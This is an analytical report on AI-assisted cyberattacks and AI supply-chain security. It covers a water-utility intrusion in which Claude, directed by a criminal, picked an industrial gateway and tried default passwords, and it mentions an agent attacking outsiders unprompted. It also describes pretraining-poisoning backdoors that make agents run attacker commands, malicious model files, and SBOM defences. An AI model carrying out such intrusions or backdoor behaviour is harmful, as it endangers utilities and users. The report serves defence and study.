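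Attackers may soon have similar help from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that the best of these, GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. If that gap holds, an open model could match the May result on Cooling Tower by around the end of 2026, though this is an extrapolation. The Decoder reports that one full-length attempt at a range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, so cost would probably deter few attackers. Once an attacker has downloaded a model, the company that made it can't cut off access the way it could by closing an account on its own service.

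### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026, before AISI had published either result, an unidentified attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. The same attacker hacked several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit, a security firm, recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to help with the utility's case. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious AI-written scripts.

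Claude did most of the technical work, planning the intrusion, writing the tools and revising them when they failed. The main tool was a 17,000-line Python program that assembled publicly known techniques into 49 modules. Another program, for controlling hacked machines, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, OpenAI said that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the hacked systems, and that it had banned the accounts.

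After the break-in, the attacker had Claude survey the utility's internal network. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, with a web page where staff could monitor and control equipment. It identified the gateway as a route towards the plant and rated it a valuable target because a water utility is critical infrastructure. According to Dragos, the attacker had not previously shown any interest in operational technology (OT) or meaningful knowledge of it.

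Claude's conduct still differs in kind from AISI's July incident, in which an agent attacked outsiders without being told to. At Monterrey, a criminal had ordered the break-in and the survey, and Claude chose which discovery deserved attention.

The gateway's login page asked for a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of default passwords and others suited to the victim, then tried them automatically. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports two rounds of attempts. All failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network or could see anything inside it.

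Dragos nevertheless credits the AI tools with developing a "viable access pathway" to the plant. This is generous, because the attack never got past the login page. Its claims about speed are more convincing. Dragos estimates that Claude cut days or weeks of programming to hours and identified the gateway much sooner than a person working by hand would have. Nobody did the same work without AI for comparison, but the size of the tools and the dates on which they changed make the estimate plausible.

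It is harder to say how much expertise Claude contributed. Claude knew what an industrial gateway was and why it mattered, but a patient intruder could probably have learned that by looking up the product. Help Net Security goes too far in arguing that Claude supplied the knowledge whose scarcity has held back attacks on plants. The intruder at the Israeli food producer knew which valve positions would destroy a compressor, but Claude never got far enough at Monterrey to show whether it could have worked out the equivalent for a water pump.

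Even so, help with finding the plant matters, because attackers might otherwise have overlooked it. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an earlier analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that using machine learning to model an industrial process would help skilled attackers but not weaker ones. Language models seem to help weaker attackers too, at least with the early stages.

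### The remaining step to physical damage

Neither Cooling Tower nor Monterrey shows AI causing physical damage, and the two cases have opposite weaknesses as evidence. In Cooling Tower, AISI knew which model it was testing, repeated the test, and saw the model complete an attack on a control system, but nobody was defending the network. The Monterrey attacker faced a real organisation with real passwords, but this was a single attack with a person in charge, and it stopped outside the plant.

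Cooling Tower is weak evidence that a newer model would have succeeded at Monterrey, because AISI built the range to be vulnerable. A stronger model might have found a way around the login page, but it could not have guessed a good password much faster.

A later campaign has come closer to the machinery. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August warning from the US National Security Agency and four other agencies, describes attackers who look for Siemens controllers exposed to the internet. They use AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, that can read and change a controller's memory. The scripts build on an existing open-source library for Siemens equipment. This should help attackers avoid using a library for the wrong manufacturer, an error that Rashid and colleagues found in many AI-written scripts.

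The agencies believe that the attackers are studying their targets and testing methods in preparation for later disruption. They list writing to controllers among the attackers' techniques, a stage no one reached at Monterrey. But the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies attribute the scripts to AI, but their advisory doesn't explain how they know.

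Other attackers have managed without such scripts, and AI would save them little effort against a controller that accepts connections from anyone. Help Net Security describes a group, which US agencies believe has links to Iran, that used the manufacturer's own configuration software to connect to exposed controllers. The group copied project files and changed the figures on operators' screens.

AI would help attackers more if it could replace years of experience in a particular industry. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports on tests in which Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking the kind of PLCs that water utilities use. Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann told TechTarget she worries about AI absorbing technical drawings and process manuals from public sources and teaching anyone determined enough. Her concern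 is reasonable, but manuals describe how equipment should work, and engineers often don't record the workarounds they add over the years. Where records do exist, an attacker could steal them from the plant. Dragos has found several groups doing something similar, taking configuration files and alarm data to learn how to disrupt a process.

Machine learning might also help attackers hide the damage. CSET describes how they could falsify a plant's data to conceal an attack, and how they could generate fake sensor readings with a model trained on data from the plant's own network. Generated readings could vary as real ones do, which would make them harder to spot than Stuxnet's looped readings, which repeated exactly.

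### Defences that these cases test

The Monterrey attacker could reach the gateway's login page from an ordinary office network. NSA and its partners recommend a buffer network between IT and OT, so that no office computer connects directly to the plant. Where the office only needs to read data, they suggest a one-way gateway, which lets data out of the plant but not in. A one-way gateway would not have met all of Monterrey's needs, because staff used the platform for control as well as monitoring. Plants that operate machinery from the office have to accept some risk.

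Strong authentication was the most visibly effective defense. The password kept the attacker out, even though it was the only thing protecting the page. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from another device, would have kept the attacker out even with the right password, and the agencies recommend this for all remote access to OT. They also advise owners to password-protect the controllers themselves and restrict which workstations can program them. These measures work whether the attacker is a person or a model, since a stolen password isn't enough to log in without the second code.

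Some owners don't know that their controllers are exposed. The advisory warns that contractors with remote access may have connected equipment to the internet without the plant's knowledge. Its first recommendation is to inventory the controllers. Owners can then install security updates and compare the software on each controller with a trusted copy.

Dragos argues that prevention alone will become less effective as models improve, and that plants also need to monitor their OT networks. It sells a monitoring product, one of several that the agencies name as examples. Monterrey is weak support for the argument, because prevention worked there. Still, trying a long list of passwords against one login page is easy to detect, and a utility that watched for it would have had a good chance of discovering the intruder in its office network. AISI's ranges don't penalise models for setting off alarms,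 so they can't show whether a model would set off fewer if it had to. AISI plans to add active defences to future ranges, which would make the results more useful to plant owners.

Plants also use AI in their own OT to predict failures or advise operators, and a misled system could do harm from inside the boundary. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in OT. The agencies ask owners to understand the risks, consider whether AI suits the task, test and govern the systems they adopt, and keep people overseeing them. Oversight may also need to include fixed rules, like the check Arunkumar and colleagues placed outside their maintenance agent. For example, a plant could have the controller reject any pressure or speed outside the range its engineers have approved.

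## Tampering with the data, models and tools used to build AI

A company that adopts an AI model has little chance of finding sabotage by reading it. A reviewer reading a program may notice a line that sends passwords to an unknown address, but a model's weights, also called parameters, are only numbers, and a model can have 13 billion of them. No single number corresponds to a rule such as "run this command when you see that phrase". Cesarano and Monperrus point out that people can work out what scripts and settings do by inspecting them, but can't do this with weights.

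A model may also be derived from several others. Developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers (distillation) or merge several models by averaging their weights. The new model inherits traits from each source model, but its file doesn't show which traits came from which.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the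 training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. The models were meant to write gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. At the standard ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of that data, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 such documents.

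The researchers found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task, to create a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a similar fine-tuning attack, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000. But fine-tuning data often comes from contractors, so outsiders may find it harder to reach than the public web.

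Gibberish does little harm, and users would notice it. The largest model was small by the standards of leading AI companies. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data. Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

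### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour and continued the experiment through post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that write commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

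With 0.1% of the original training text poisoned, the largest agent could be triggered by ordinary text that might occur in a user's own request. It produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts containing this kind of trigger, and the average success rate on a single attempt was 50.9%. A rare string, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads, worked much less often, at 10.5% over 32 attempts and 1.8% on one.

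This backdoor took far more poison than the gibberish one did. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 shorter documents, which held about 500,000 tokens, roughly the amount that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment. With that little poison, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts each. The comparison is loose, because the models and training differed and the 1.4% comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues tested the smaller amounts only with the rare trigger, which was the weaker one, so the ordinary-text trigger might still work well with much less poison.

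The result shows that a harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training, which the 2025 experiment had left in doubt, but it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to plant one. It also can't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as training data grows, because all three sizes of model trained on the same amount of text.

Larger models were more vulnerable. The ordinary trigger succeeded 13.1% of the time in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Their concern is reasonable, but it extrapolates far beyond 4 billion parameters, and the middle model's results ranged from 24% to 84% across three training runs.

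Normal testing would not have exposed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks before post-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

### Making the whole model worse

A saboteur might instead want a model that is worse at everything. In this case the percentage of poisoned data does matter. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poisoning raised a model's perplexity on clean text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. They found that the relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are constants fitted to the results.

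The measured values of the exponent a weren't whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. A simple theory would put a at 2, because training moves the weights towards the point of lowest error, near which the error curve is almost flat. A little poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the error grows with the square of the shift, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that no smooth theory of this kind can produce exponents like those measured. They propose that rare, extreme examples in the data are responsible, though for real language models they present this only as a hypothesis.

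General damage shrinks as the poisoned share of the training data falls, whatever the exact exponent, so a few hundred poisoned documents would hardly affect a large model's overall quality. An attacker who planted enough to lower that quality would also risk discovery, because a general decline shows up in the tests developers already run.

### Getting poison into the data

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the dataset themselves. A real attacker has to publish it where a web crawler will find it, and it then has to get past the developer's filters. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. If that is right, an attacker could achieve even the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used.

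Wikipedia is only a small part of most training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers could also plant text on public discussion pages, which let strangers add to someone else's website. It also gave a method for estimating how much planted text survives crawling and filtering, a question earlier work had mostly ignored.

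If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a filter has to remove nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker posts 10,000 poisoned documents and the filter removes 97%. The remaining 300 would still exceed the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. The same filter would be a much greater obstacle to an attacker who needed 100 million poisoned tokens.

### Model files that run code

An attacker can also put ordinary malicious code in a model file without touching the training data. Many developers have saved models with pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, which Python executes when it loads the file. These instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. Loading a malicious file can therefore let an attacker steal the user's passwords before the user runs the model, much as installing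 a malicious npm package can.

Safer formats such as safetensors store only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without running any instructions from the file. This removes the danger of the pickle format, although an attacker could still exploit a flaw in the loading program. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickle files securely, cites a 2023 security review of the safetensors library and separate research on hijacking the conversion of models to safetensors on Hugging Face. Developers who convert an old model therefore have to trust the converter too. A safe format also doesn't protect against malicious scripts supplied alongside the weights.

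Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files for dangerous instructions, using lists of functions to allow and block. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) argues that such lists are inevitably incomplete. A list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function not on it, while a strict list of permitted ones flags harmless models that use unusual functions.

Counts from these scans are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Cesarano and Monperrus cite about a hundred malicious models that researchers disclosed in 2024, but give neither that rate nor the number of models scanned, so we can't tell from the count how common malicious models are.

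When nearly all models are harmless, even a scanner with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a hub has a million models, 100 of them malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of the malicious ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Users would probably learn to ignore the alarms. These error rates are invented, but if hubs published their scanners' actual rates, users could judge how seriously to take a warning.

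### The repository with 244,000 downloads

In May 2026 a malicious repository reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security firm HiddenLayer, reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

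HiddenLayer considers the download figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", so they don't show how many people downloaded the repository, let alone how many were victims. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that appeared to be automatically generated. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake, and it makes it likely that downloads were faked too.

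Download counts are also easy to inflate. According to its *Models Download Stats*, Hugging Face counts every request for certain files as a download, even requests only for information about the file. Its *Hub documentation* adds that it does not adjust the figures for repeated downloads by the same user. Reaching 244,000 in 18 hours takes fewer than four requests a second, which one ordinary computer could send. None of this shows how many downloads were real, and HiddenLayer gives no number of victims.

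The malware infected a computer only when a user ran a script, as the repository's instructions said to, and it worked only on Windows. It stole saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Storing the weights in a safer format would not have helped, because the attack didn't depend on loading them. The script fetched its commands from another site, so the attacker could change the malware without changing anything on Hugging Face.

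*Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026*, a report from the security company Rubrik (Malik, 2026), lists the 244,000 downloads among the year's most serious exposures without mentioning that they were probably fake. The attacker presumably inflated the count to make the repository look popular, and reports that repeat it without that warning make the attack look bigger than anyone has established.

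### Do ordinary defences fail for AI?

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the usual protections for software don't carry over to AI systems. Three of their reasons, each partly right, are that training is non-deterministic, that the parts of an AI system depend on one another's behaviour in ways nobody records, and that models have several ancestors.

Training is non-deterministic, so even honest runs produce different weights, and an auditor can't expose tampering by repeating the training and comparing the results. But Cesarano and Monperrus accept that other steps, such as preparing the data and converting the finished file, can give identical results each time, so auditors could check those by repeating them and keep special measures for the training itself. Developers could in principle also make training more repeatable by fixing the order of the arithmetic, though this would probably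 slow it somewhat.

Perfectly repeatable training would not stop data poisoning. An auditor who retrained a model on the same poisoned data would get the same backdoor, just as rebuilding XZ Utils from the same corrupted material would reproduce its backdoor. Souly and colleagues repeated each of their set-ups three times with different random starting points, and 250 malicious documents still reliably poisoned the models.

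The second reason is that some parts work together only in particular versions, which Cesarano and Monperrus call behavioural coupling. An adapter, for example, is a small set of extra weights that works properly only with the exact model it was trained on, and no installer checks that the two match. Similarly, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months after changes to the model, which could have disrupted any product that relied on it.

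Ordinary programs have this problem too, because an update can change what a component does without changing how other programs call it. Developers who keep their own copy of a model can record its digital fingerprint and refuse to run the adapter with a model that doesn't match. They can't do this when the model runs on its maker's computers, although some makers let customers choose a dated version until it is withdrawn. Coupling mainly affects reliability, but it could also help a saboteur, since people who are used to unexplained changes in quality may not suspect tampering.

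Ordinary software and AI models can both have many ancestors, but they differ in how easily one ancestor's contribution can be removed. A package usually remains identifiable inside the finished program, where someone can find and replace it. After a merger or distillation, nobody can simply remove one parent model's contribution from the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus instead base the contrast on the number of ancestors. They describe each piece of ordinary software as having a single parent, which is doubtful because their own reference system draws on 11,508 transitive packages.

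Records of the data and earlier models used to build a model would therefore be valuable, but they are often missing. In December 2023 researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but no system linked the dataset to all the models derived from it. Models trained on a poisoned dataset would be just as hard to trace. Records are missing partly because companies have legal and competitive reasons to keep their training data secret, which better technology alone won't change.

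The tools for building AI are ordinary software, so ordinary defences apply to them. These defences are important because one automated pipeline may publish packages, export models and deploy them. An intruder who steals the pipeline's credentials, as in the LiteLLM attack, could tamper with all of these.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Scanning for malicious code is a different task from looking for malicious behaviour. Code that steals passwords has to call functions that open files or send data. People know which kinds of instruction are dangerous, so a scanner can look for them, though it will miss some. A backdoor in the weights needs no such instructions, so a file containing one can be in a safe format and pass every malware scan. It can also carry its maker's genuine signature.

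Testers could instead run the model and try to set off the backdoor, but they would have to guess the trigger. The models that Hu and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. Even if a tester knew the trigger was three tokens long, there would be about 3.5 quadrillion combinations (151,669³), and trying a million a second would take about 110 years. Cleverer searches exist, but a tester usually doesn't know the length of the trigger, what the backdoor does or whether there is one.

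The ordinary-text trigger would be easier to find by accident, because it also worked with examples that never appeared in the poisoned documents. A tester who included the right kind of text would have seen the malicious command in about half of attempts. But the attacker can choose text that is common at the targeted company and rare elsewhere, so general tests by the model's maker might never include it.

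Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. A program outside the model could block downloads from unknown addresses or ask a person to approve them, even if nobody had found the trigger. This works against the backdoor they planted, which always produces much the same command. It would be much less effective against a backdoor that made a coding agent write subtly flawed software, because each command would look normal and the harm would be in the code. Hu and colleagues haven't shown that poisoning can plant such a backdoor, but they call it a particularly concerning case for future work.

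## What an SBOM records and how it is used

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and the dependencies between them. Companies often learn that a component is dangerous only when an outsider discovers it, and they then have to work out which of their products contain it. This is hard when the component is a transitive dependency, meaning that another component brought it in. A company that keeps an SBOM for each release can search its SBOMs instead of analyzing the products themselves.

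*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* is the current official description of what an SBOM records. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with 17 partner agencies on 29 July 2026, to replace a 2021 version by another US agency. It sets out what suppliers should record and what buyers should ask for, but imposes no new legal duties.

### The 17 fields

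Eight of the 17 fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependency relationships, hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash. The other nine describe the SBOM itself: who made it and when, its version number, the name and version of both the tool and the data format, the stage of development at which the author made it, and the author's digital signature.

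Suppose the firm with the booking website starts selling hotels an assistant that answers guests' questions. Its programmers build the assistant with FastAPI, a popular web framework, and run its language model with vLLM, a library that loads a model and passes requests to it. They download an open-weight model and train it further on a dataset of past questions and answers. Release 2.3 of the assistant would have hundreds of components, but a shortened SBOM might list these five. The firm and the details in the table are fictional, but the vulnerabilities that will affect the firm are real.

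| Component | Version | Identifier | Hash (shortened) | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest assistant | 2.3 | pkg:generic/guest-assistant@2.3 | 41c7… | FastAPI, vLLM |
| FastAPI | 0.136.0 | pkg:pypi/fastapi@0.136.0 | a90e… | Starlette |
| Starlette | 1.0.0 | pkg:pypi/starlette@1.0.0 | 7b1d… | none shown |
| vLLM | 0.21.0 | pkg:pypi/vllm@0.21.0 | e35f… | FastAPI, OpenCV |
| OpenCV | 4.13.0 | pkg:pypi/opencv-python-headless@4.13.0 | 08c2… | none shown |

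A tool can use the last column to draw the whole dependency tree. The programmers chose FastAPI and vLLM, and those two brought in Starlette, which handles web requests, and OpenCV, which processes images and video.

A component is hard to find by name alone because people write names differently. The identifiers in the table are Package-URLs (PURLs), which combine the registry, the package's exact name there and its version. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) names, which include the vendor. NVD's *CVE-2026-48818*, an entry for a flaw in Starlette, lists the vendor as "encode", although the project's code is now on GitHub under the account Kludex. A tool that recorded Kludex as the vendor could miss the match. The PURL avoids this problem because PyPI has only one package called starlette. CPE names can also be added late. NVD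 received the notice on 17 June 2026 but didn't add the CPE name and version range until 26 June, so a tool that relied on them could not have matched the flaw for nine days. CISA asks SBOM authors to include every identifier they have, and concedes that nobody has found a universal solution.

The hash is a digital fingerprint of the component's file. If two files have the same name and version but different hashes, somebody has changed one of them. Comparing hashes would help against the attack on Trivy, where the attacker moved existing version labels to malicious code. It would not help when an attacker publishes a new version, because the SBOM would correctly record the malicious file's own hash.

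The author's signature protects the SBOM from tampering but can't show that the list is correct. Methods for checking accuracy and completeness are outside the scope of CISA's document.

### What changed after 2021

The 2021 version had seven of these fields. The new ones are the licence, the hash, the hash algorithm, and every field about the SBOM itself except its author and timestamp.

The change to the rules on coverage matters more for finding attacks. The 2021 version called only for top-level dependencies, so the firm could have listed just FastAPI and vLLM. An SBOM should now include every component, however deep in the dependency tree. Authors should also issue a new SBOM with each release, correct errors promptly, and distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. A buyer can then look for another source of the missing information or press the supplier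 for what is being withheld.

CISA also replaced the field for a component's supplier with one for its producer, because SBOM authors couldn't tell whether a distributor counted as the supplier. It justifies the stricter rules by citing better tools, and argues that recipients can now expect SBOM data to be accurate. Only measurements of real SBOMs can show whether it is.

Most tools write SBOMs in one of two formats, SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) or CycloneDX. SPDX is an ISO standard that began as a way to track software licences, and CycloneDX is an Ecma standard that was first designed for security work. They arrange the data differently, but either could record the information in the table above. CISA dropped a third format, SWID tags, because few tools supported it. It asks organisations to accept any widely used format.

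### Why two SBOMs of the same product differ

CISA's *Types of Software Bill of Material (SBOM) Documents*, which a community working group drafted, classifies SBOMs by what a tool examines to create them. Most buyers choose between SBOMs made from the source code, the build and the finished file.

A tool that works from source code reads the files in which programmers declare their dependencies. The firm could run it without changing its pipeline. But the list may include components that never reach customers, such as a testing program, and miss some that the software loads only when it runs. If the programmers haven't specified exact versions, the tool may also record a newer version of Starlette than the one in the release.

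A tool that runs during the build can record the components the pipeline actually fetched. The pipeline can then sign the SBOM and the product together, which makes it more likely that the SBOM matches the product. The firm may have to change its build process to do this, and the tool can still miss indirect dependencies.

A third tool might take the finished file apart and try to identify the components inside. A hotel could do this without the firm's help, and it is often the only option for old equipment whose source code has been lost. This method can find components that the others missed, but it relies on rules of thumb and sometimes misidentifies or overlooks components.

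A flaw from February 2026 shows how much the method used to make an SBOM can matter. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* lists it under vLLM, in versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1. Part of the problem was in FFmpeg, a video program, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* explains that the vulnerable copy of FFmpeg came bundled inside OpenCV. A tool that lists packages by their registry names would probably record OpenCV but not the FFmpeg inside it, while one that examined the finished file might find both. A search for vLLM would have been enough to find this flaw, because somebody had traced it to vLLM and published a notice, but the firm can't count on that for the next flaw in FFmpeg.

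CISA wants buyers to be able to conclude that a vulnerability doesn't affect them if the vulnerable component isn't in the SBOM. The FFmpeg case shows that this conclusion is risky when the SBOM could be incomplete. Buyers can at least use the new field for the stage of development to tell which kind of gap to expect. The SPDX format has its own labels for this, which also cover SBOMs made from a planned design, from everything installed on a machine, and from observing a program as it runs.

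### Matching a vulnerability notice

A vulnerability notice normally gives a package and a range of affected versions. A tool looks for the package's identifier in the SBOM, then checks whether the version recorded there falls within the range.

In 2026 OSTIF, an organisation that arranges security reviews of open-source software, disclosed a flaw in Starlette called BadHost. The flaw can let a stranger bypass a program's login checks, and it affects FastAPI, vLLM, LiteLLM and many other tools used to run AI models. Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710* recommends upgrading Starlette to version 1.0.1 or later. The assistant has version 1.0.0, so the tool reports a match. It can then trace the dependency relationships upwards to show that Starlette came in through FastAPI, which both the assistant and vLLM use. The programmers may never have heard of Starlette, but they now know what to upgrade and which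 parts of the assistant to test afterwards.

A match doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. BadHost affects programs whose security checks rely on the web address that Starlette reconstructs, and an SBOM doesn't record whether the assistant's checks do. A programmer would have to check the code or upgrade, and upgrading is often quicker.

The firm also has to upgrade vLLM, because upgrading Starlette would not fix a related flaw that lets people use vLLM without the required key. *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes this flaw, which affects versions from 0.3.0 up to but not including 0.22.0. The assistant uses version 0.21.0.

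### Ruling out a false alarm with VEX

Release 2.4 of the assistant includes Starlette 1.0.1, which fixes BadHost. The other Starlette notice, CVE-2026-48818, covers 1.0.1 and all earlier versions. That flaw can expose a server's login credentials, but only on Windows, and the firm supplies the assistant only for Linux. The hotels' tools still flag the release because they compare version numbers, so every hotel may ask the firm whether the flaw affects the assistant.

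The firm can answer all of them with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable record of whether a known vulnerability affects a product. The status can be "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". CISA (2023) published minimum requirements for these statements so that different companies' tools could exchange them. The firm's statement might contain the following.

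| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Guest assistant 2.4 |
| Vulnerability | CVE-2026-48818 |
| Status | Not affected |
| Reason | The flaw occurs only on Windows, and this release runs only on Linux |

A hotel's tool can read the statement and close the alarm without anyone telephoning. Suppliers already publish this kind of information about the same flaw. In the NVD entry, Red Hat listed nine products or versions as unaffected and one, AI Inference Server 3.3, as affected by default. Someone with only the SBOMs would have had to investigate every one that contained an old version of Starlette.

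The hotel has to trust the firm, which would rather not have customers worrying about its product. A VEX statement can also become false after an honest supplier issues it. According to GitLab, the vLLM flaw from February doesn't affect installations that aren't serving a video model. An older, text-only release of the assistant with vLLM 0.14.0 could therefore have been marked "not affected". If a hotel then replaced the model with one that accepts video, the statement would become false for that installation, but the hotel's tool might go on suppressing the alarm.

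### Replaying the LiteLLM attack

An SBOM is less useful against a malicious version, because that version may do its harm before anybody writes a notice about it. Suppose an earlier release of the assistant also used LiteLLM, which passes requests to different companies' models, and the firm's pipeline always installed the latest version.

Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, date the upload of the first malicious version, 1.82.7, to 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026 in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). They and the project's security notice both put the time until quarantine at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* on the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks (2026), however, gives 1 hour 19 minutes until the first user reported the malware and 2 hours 32 minutes until PyPI quarantined it.

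PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is more plausible than 40 minutes, both because PyPI runs the registry and because the figure fits the download counts better. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions. Over 40 minutes, the malicious downloads would average nearly 3,000 a minute, well above that normal rate. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, they average about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations took the newest version. Many of the malicious downloads would have come from automated builds, so the number of affected organisations must be far lower.

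Now suppose the firm's pipeline built the assistant at 11:30 that morning. By then the attacker had also uploaded version 1.82.8. The pipeline installed it because it was the newest version, and the malware ran during installation and stole the credentials it could find. The pipeline then finished the build and produced an SBOM that accurately listed LiteLLM 1.82.8 and its hash. A vulnerability check would have passed then, because nobody had yet reported the attack.

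OSV's machine-readable notice, *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), lists the malicious versions and records that GitHub reviewed it at 14:25 UTC on 25 March, nearly 28 hours after the upload. The firm can now search its stored SBOMs and find the 11:30 build within seconds. It can withdraw only that build, tell the hotels that received it, and replace every credential that the build machine could reach.

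Without the SBOM, the firm would struggle to find out what the 11:30 build had contained. Running the build again wouldn't help, because LiteLLM's team and PyPI had deleted the malicious versions by 16:00 on the day of the attack, so the pipeline would fetch a clean one. Engineers would have to search the build logs, if anyone had kept them.

But the firm has still lost its credentials. Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also objects to relying on an inventory produced at the end of a build, because it can't catch malware that ran earlier. PyPI recommends two measures that act before installation. One is a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of each package, so the pipeline would have kept using the LiteLLM version it already had. The other is a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore any release published within, say, the last three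 days. Either would have protected the firm. A three-day cooldown would also have blocked the malicious release of telnyx, another package in the same campaign, because that release was up for only 3 hours 42 minutes.

A cooldown works only if someone else discovers the malware before it ends. It would not have stopped the PyPI package that stole Amazon credentials undetected for more than three years. A cooldown can also delay urgent fixes, so Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that update dependencies automatically, ignore cooldowns for security updates by default.

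### Developers' own machines

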